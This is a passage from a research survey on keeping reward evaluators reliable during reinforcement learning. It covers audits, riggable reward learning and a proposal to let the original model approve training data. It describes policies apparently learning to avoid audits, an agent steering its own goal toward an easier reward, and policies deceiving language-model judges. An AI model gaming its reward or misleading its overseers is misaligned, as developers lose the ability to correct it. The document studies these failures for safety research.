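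The table also suggests diminishing returns from more auditing. Training produced about 307,000 responses, so a 5% audit rate meant roughly 15,000 audits and a 20% rate meant roughly 61,000. The extra 46,000 audits added less than one percentage point. With human auditors, even 15,000 judgements would be expensive.

Targeted audits checked a response whenever the learned reward model gave it a much higher score than a second reward model from another family did. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's responses, but the two models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than random selection. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which is weak evidence that the policy had learned to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was within the margin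 of error.

In these tests, Wang and colleagues used one pairing of policy and reward model, with three runs for each audited condition. They assumed a trusted reward that stays reliable on whatever the policy produces. They used the audit results only to change the policy's reward, but the results could also serve as new training labels for the reward model.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

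A refresh gives the agent's behaviour some influence over its future goals. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent can steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

Suppose a household robot adopts the goal given by the first person it asks. By default, it meets someone who tells it to clean the garage, which is hard. It can instead take a detour to someone who will tell it to clean the kitchen, which is easy. The detour lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function.

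| What the robot does | Score by the kitchen reward | Score by the garage reward | Reward function it adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detour, cleans the garage | 0 | 5 | Garage |
| Detour, cleans the kitchen | 9 | −1 | Kitchen |
| No detour, cleans the kitchen | 10 | 0 | Garage |

If the robot maximises its score under the reward function it will end up with, it takes the detour and scores 9. Cleaning the kitchen without the detour is better by 1 under both reward functions, but the robot rejects that option because skipping the detour would leave it with the garage reward and a score of 0. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse than an available alternative under every reward function it might adopt.

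They also define a stricter property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it works only by discovering facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't determine. Suppose the robot considers the two chores equally likely to be the right one and flips a coin to choose its goal. The flip doesn't change the average outcome, so the robot hasn't rigged the process, but it has influenced its goal with an event that reveals nothing about what anyone wants. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse is true if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

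Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe two uninfluenceable designs. In one, the robot treats people's answers as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward, so it gains nothing by seeking out an answer it can already predict. But the designers must specify how people's answers depend on the intended reward. If the designers assume that people never make mistakes, the robot will misread mistaken answers and interpret later corrections through the same false assumption.

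Alternatively, the robot could adopt the reward function it *would* have learned by following a fixed default policy. The detour then doesn't affect its goal. But the robot needs a causal model good enough to work out what people would have told it, and the default policy has to lead to informative answers. The answers also cover only situations the default policy would reach, the same limitation Christiano and colleagues found with early data.

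Ordinary training on single responses gives the policy no direct incentive to manipulate a refresh, because its return ends before the refresh happens. The incentive appears if the return spans several refreshes and the agent can predict their effect. MCVL removes this incentive within each test, because the evaluator from before the test scores both copies. Even without the incentive, the policy's behaviour determines much of the data for the next evaluator.

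### Letting the original model approve its training data

*Consent-Based RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a judge that never changes. Developers save a copy of the language model before reinforcement learning begins. During training, this copy reviews each trajectory, and the new model learns only from those the copy approves. In the post's example, a delivery agent exploring at random discovers that it can save time by driving over pedestrians. The saved copy would reject that trajectory, so training would not reinforce the behaviour. The post reports no experiments.

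The proposal depends on the original model having good values. It also judges the trajectory itself, while MCVL predicts what the agent will do after learning from the trajectory. A trajectory that looks harmless might still shift the model's character during training. The post argues that language models can detect subtle details and could predict which traits a trajectory would reinforce. It suggests checking those predictions by training a model on the trajectories and comparing it with one instructed to show the predicted trait.

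Developers could also save checkpoints during training and use several of them to evaluate the same trajectory. If the original rates it acceptable and a later one doesn't, a person would examine the trajectory, and developers would look for the point in training where the ratings diverged. Agreement between checkpoints is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluators, because the checkpoints share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with shared pretraining tend to share errors.

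The original model may also lack concepts that the new one has learned. Suppose the delivery agent hits a box, and only the newer model can detect that a person is inside. The original model rates the collision as acceptable, and training then reinforces hitting such boxes. A later checkpoint helps only if it can detect the person and still rates the collision as bad, and developers may not have saved such a checkpoint.

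The post gives two replies. The first is that the trained model may still judge the behaviour to be bad even while doing it, as a smoker may disapprove of smoking, so its judgement would still differ from the original's. This prediction would fail if training changed the judgement along with the behaviour. The second is that developers could teach the original model the missing concepts by training it to predict trajectories from the new environment, labelled as the work of a naive explorer to discourage the model from imitating them. This would refresh the judge's knowledge, but nobody has shown that it would leave the judge's values unchanged.

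A commenter on the post objects that the policy will learn to get the judge's approval. If the judge catches 90% of the ways to perform a hack, training will still reinforce the other 10% if they earn high reward, and they will become more common. This can happen even if developers only leave out rejected trajectories and add no penalty. Another comment notes that a delivery robot has little opportunity to persuade a judge through its driving. A language model, however, can produce text that misleads the judge. The concern is realistic, since policies learned to deceive language-model judges in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

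One commenter suggests letting the AI change the learning process itself, including its reward, instead of only approving trajectories, but concedes that this would require even more trust in the AI. According to the post, reviewing every trajectory would cost more than ordinary training, but developers could reuse the approved data for later models.

### What a refresh requires

If developers retrain the evaluator on new labels, those labels must be closer to the intended reward than the evaluator's current scores, and they must cover what the policy does now. Rewards from a faulty environment and labels generated by the evaluator itself don't meet the first requirement. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling new labels with old ones, but any systematic mistake in the old labels would carry over into every later evaluator.

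Before adopting a retrained evaluator, developers can test it on trusted comparisons not used in its training. With 400 comparisons and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a fall to 75% would usually be noticeable. The comparisons should include recent outputs and known harmful ones, such as the wrong-drawer failures that the reward model scored wrongly in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Developers also need new test comparisons from time to time, because repeatedly choosing evaluators by the same test favours those that do well on it by chance.

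Developers can keep the old evaluator without collecting new labels. They can score the current policy with both the old and new versions and investigate any large disagreement, such as the one about the robot arm's button that would result from retraining on the observed reward. But a legitimate correction can also cause a large disagreement, as when the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid reverses the agent's rewards. Someone who knows what the task is for has to decide which version is right.
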